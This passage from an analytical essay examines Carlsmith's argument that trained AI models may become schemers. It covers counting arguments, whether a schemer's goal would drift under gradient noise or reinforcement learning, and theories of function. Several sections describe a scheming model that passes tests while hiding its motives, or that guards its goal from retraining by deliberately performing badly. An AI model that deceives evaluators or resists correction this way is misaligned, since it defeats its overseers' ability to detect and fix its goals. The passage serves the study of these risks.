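Carlsmith himself does not accept the step from 3 to 4 as it stands, because it treats training as equally likely to produce any of the individual models. He compares this to predicting where Bob will eat by counting restaurants. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may choose the Mexican one because he prefers Mexican food. Training can also overcome a very large ratio. If schemers outnumber non-schemers by $2^{100}$ to one, but each training step can halve the range of possible goals, then 100 extra steps are enough to overcome the difference, and a large training run may have a million steps.

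He relies instead on a vaguer version: a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until we have a good reason to dismiss it. He calls this argument "unprincipled and informal", but he estimates a 25 per cent chance of scheming in advanced, goal-directed models trained with standard methods.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Many more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. They therefore see no reason to trust counting arguments about a network's goals.

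One reply is that engineers had worked hard to prevent overfitting before networks generalised so well, so today's networks don't show that it was wrong to expect overfitting. No one has done the same work on scheming yet. This reply has some force, but the earlier experiment with randomly drawn parameters counts against it, because small networks generalised from a few examples without any gradient training.

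The comparison with overfitting refutes the claim that we can predict a network's goals just by counting the possible ones, but it does not show that training favours harmless goals. We know that networks generalise because we can test them on new data. Comparable evidence about motives is harder to get because a schemer would try to pass the tests.

Earlier results show that minibatch noise varies in strength from place to place and moves a network only in certain directions. It therefore probably doesn't make the network wander freely among all the models with equally low loss and spend equal time at each. Step 4 would be more plausible if it did. It is also unclear whether noise changes a network's goals at all.

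### Would a neutral goal wander?

Carlsmith describes an argument he first heard from Katja Grace. Suppose a model performs well in training because it wants to escape later and make paperclips. If it wanted to make staples instead, it would have the same reason to perform well. The content of its goal therefore doesn't affect its performance, so the loss doesn't keep the goal from changing. The goal may "float around" among those that lead to scheming, much as a neutral gene variant becomes more or less common by chance.

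The argument works for mutation but runs into difficulty with gradient noise. Suppose a network has two weights, $p$ for paperclips and $s$ for staples, and its effort on the task is $p + s$. On each example the best effort is $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ varies from example to example, so the loss is

$$\tfrac12(p+s-1-\varepsilon)^2.$$

Both weights have the same gradient, $p + s - 1 - \varepsilon$, so $p$ and $s$ always change by the same amount and the difference $p - s$ stays constant. If the network starts with $p = 1$ and $s = 0$, noise makes its total effort fluctuate but does not shift any weight from paperclips to staples.

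If we train the same network by mutation, the average loss depends only on $p + s$, so the difference $p - s$ drifts freely. If each mutation changes the two weights independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference will typically have changed by about 1 after 5,000 accepted mutations. That is enough to turn a network with only the paperclip goal into one that weights both goals equally.

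More generally, if changing the goal in some direction would not affect the loss on any example, every example's gradient is zero in that direction, and so is the noise. SGD would therefore leave a perfectly neutral goal unchanged, whereas mutation alters neutral genes as readily as useful ones. The argument needs goals that are neutral on average but not on each example, or some process other than this noise that changes perfectly neutral goals.

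Weight decay is one such process, because it shrinks weights whether or not they affect the loss. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, the difference $p - s$ shrinks by 0.003 per cent per step, and after 100,000 steps about 5 per cent of the original difference remains. The paperclip-seeker now pursues paperclips and staples almost equally. But this change is steady, goes in one direction and would happen without noise, so it does not resemble drift.

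Even the direction depends on how the network stores its goal. If each of the two weights is the product of two equal parameters, weight decay shrinks $p$ and $s$ by the same proportion and the loss restores them by the same proportion, so the mixture doesn't change.

Shared parameters are a more realistic source of change. In a large network, the parameters that represent a goal probably also serve other functions, and updates that improve those functions will alter the goal as a side effect. Carlsmith gives the example of an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away afterwards, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. Carlsmith thinks the altruist is more likely to come to love good brick-stacking than to keep his values intact, because skills and values are not stored separately.

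In this example the values change in a definite direction, towards whatever helps with the work. Noise from other tasks can also change the goal through shared parameters, but the loss on those tasks may pull the parameters back. The goal drifts freely only if the other tasks add noise without, on average, favouring any particular value.

A very slight average preference can be enough to end the wandering. Suppose the gradient along the direction of the goal has an average of $g$ and a standard deviation of $s_g$ between examples. If these stay constant and the minibatches are independent, then after $T$ steps the directed movement is $\eta g T$ and the typical random movement is $\eta s_g\sqrt{T/B}$. The random part is larger only if

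$$\frac{g}{s_g} < \frac{1}{\sqrt{BT}},$$

where $BT$ is the number of examples used. After a million steps with batches of 100, the average gradient would have to be less than one ten-thousandth of the typical difference between examples. This resembles the biologists' notion of an effectively neutral allele, whose advantage is too small for the population's size. A goal that counts as effectively neutral over a short run may not do so over a long one.

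Even if the average gradient did not push a network's goal in any direction, noise could still bias how the goal drifted, because the network would spend longer at goals where the noise was weaker.

### A goal that the model writes down

The comparison with a neutral gene works much better in reinforcement learning if the model's reasoning includes a statement of its goal. A simple form of reinforcement learning makes every word in an attempt more likely if the attempt earned more reward than average, and less likely if it earned less. This applies even to words that had nothing to do with the result.

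Suppose a model writes "paperclips" in its reasoning with probability $p$, and "staples" otherwise, and the choice does not affect its reward. If it writes "paperclips" in an attempt that goes well for other reasons, that word becomes more likely next time. Write $\theta$ for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $A$ for the amount by which the reward exceeds its average. With one attempt per update, $\theta$ changes by $\eta A(1-p)$ if the model wrote "paperclips" and by $-\eta A p$ if it wrote "staples". The average change is zero, and the variance is

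$$\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)\,p(1-p).$$

This contains the factor $p(1-p)$ from the Wright-Fisher model. If $\eta = 0.1$ and $A$ has a standard deviation of 1, then 400 updates starting from $p = 0.5$ typically change the log-odds by nearly 1, enough to move $p$ to about 0.7 or 0.3. At $p = 0.99$, each update is typically only a fifth as large as at $p = 0.5$, so a model that strongly favours one word will tend to keep favouring it. Unlike a rare allele, however, the rarer word never disappears completely.

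This is drift by Millstein's standard, or very close to it. Which of the two words an attempt uses has no causal effect on whether it earns high reward, so training samples the words indiscriminately. Averaging over more attempts in each update weakens the effect, just as a larger population weakens genetic drift.

The calculation concerns what a model writes, which may not be what it pursues. It also assumes that nothing else constrains the choice of words. An experimenter could test the calculation by giving a model two equally useful words for a goal, training many copies with different seeds, and measuring how far their preferences spread at different numbers of attempts per update. Testing the copies in a new situation, where pursuing paperclips and pursuing staples require different actions, would show whether their behaviour had changed with their words.

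### Could a model hold its own goal in place?

A schemer that wanted to protect its goal would have a reason to stop that goal from being neutral. Carlsmith considers a model that regularly checks whether it still wants paperclips and deliberately performs badly if it does not. Changing the goal would then raise the loss, so the gradient would oppose the change. But the gradient depends on the effect of very small changes, so the model would have to react to those too. Training might also remove the check. Carlsmith's intuition is that protecting a goal this way would be hard, at least for models that are not far more capable than humans, but he does not assess it in detail.

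More simply, the model might expect its goal to change and stop cooperating. A paperclip-seeker that expects to become a staple-seeker gains little by performing well in training. But the staple-seeker would not perform well either, for the same reason, so training would not favor it and the paperclip-seeker's goal would be safe. Both would then have a reason to cooperate, which would make the staple-seeker an equally good alternative again, and the argument would repeat. Carlsmith does not try to resolve this circularity, but he guesses that if training really would turn one goal into the other, and the model knew this, it would not try to perform well for the sake of its goal.

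A schemer might also tolerate some change in its goal. If the goal shifts from making paperclips to making blue paperclips, little is lost by the original standard, since blue paperclips are still paperclips. So drift defeats the schemer's plan only if the goal moves far enough, and how far it moves depends on the details above.

### Does an internal state need a noisy history to have a function?

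Some philosophers use selection to explain what a network's internal states are for, or what they mean. Sober's definition of an adaptation suggests how this could work. A trait is an adaptation for doing something if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because the trait caused organisms to do that thing. The heart is an adaptation for pumping blood but not for thumping, because there was selection for hearts that pumped blood and the thumping only came with it.

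Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that some language models have internal states that refer to things in the world. On their account, a state refers to a thing only if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information. The hoof neuron in the farm-animal classifier could meet both conditions, since training shaped its weights to respond to hooves because doing so lowered the loss. The grass neuron also carries information, but training did not shape it to do so.

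None of this requires gradient noise. In full-batch training, which has none, the hoof neuron's weights still change because the change lowers the loss. A stricter theorist might say that functions require real competition between variants, not just a gradient showing how the loss would change. On that view, a single run may confer no functions, and adding noise would not help because there would still be only one network in training.

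Noise could matter to someone who thinks that a trait has a function only while something actively preserves it. Once a network without noise or weight decay reaches a minimum, its gradient is zero and training stops changing the hoof neuron. With noise, small disturbances keep pushing the neuron's weights away from their best values and the average gradient keeps pushing them back, much as selection removes harmful mutations from a useful gene. But weight decay also disturbs the weights, so even on this view the disturbance doesn't have to be random.

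On a selection-based account, if a model's goal wandered from paperclips to staples, the model would pursue something different, but its concepts of paperclips and staples would keep their functions. The paperclip concept probably gets its function from early training on text, where it helped to predict words about paperclips. A separate link connects that concept to the model's goal. If a link to staples would have given the same loss, training did not select the existing link for leading to paperclips.
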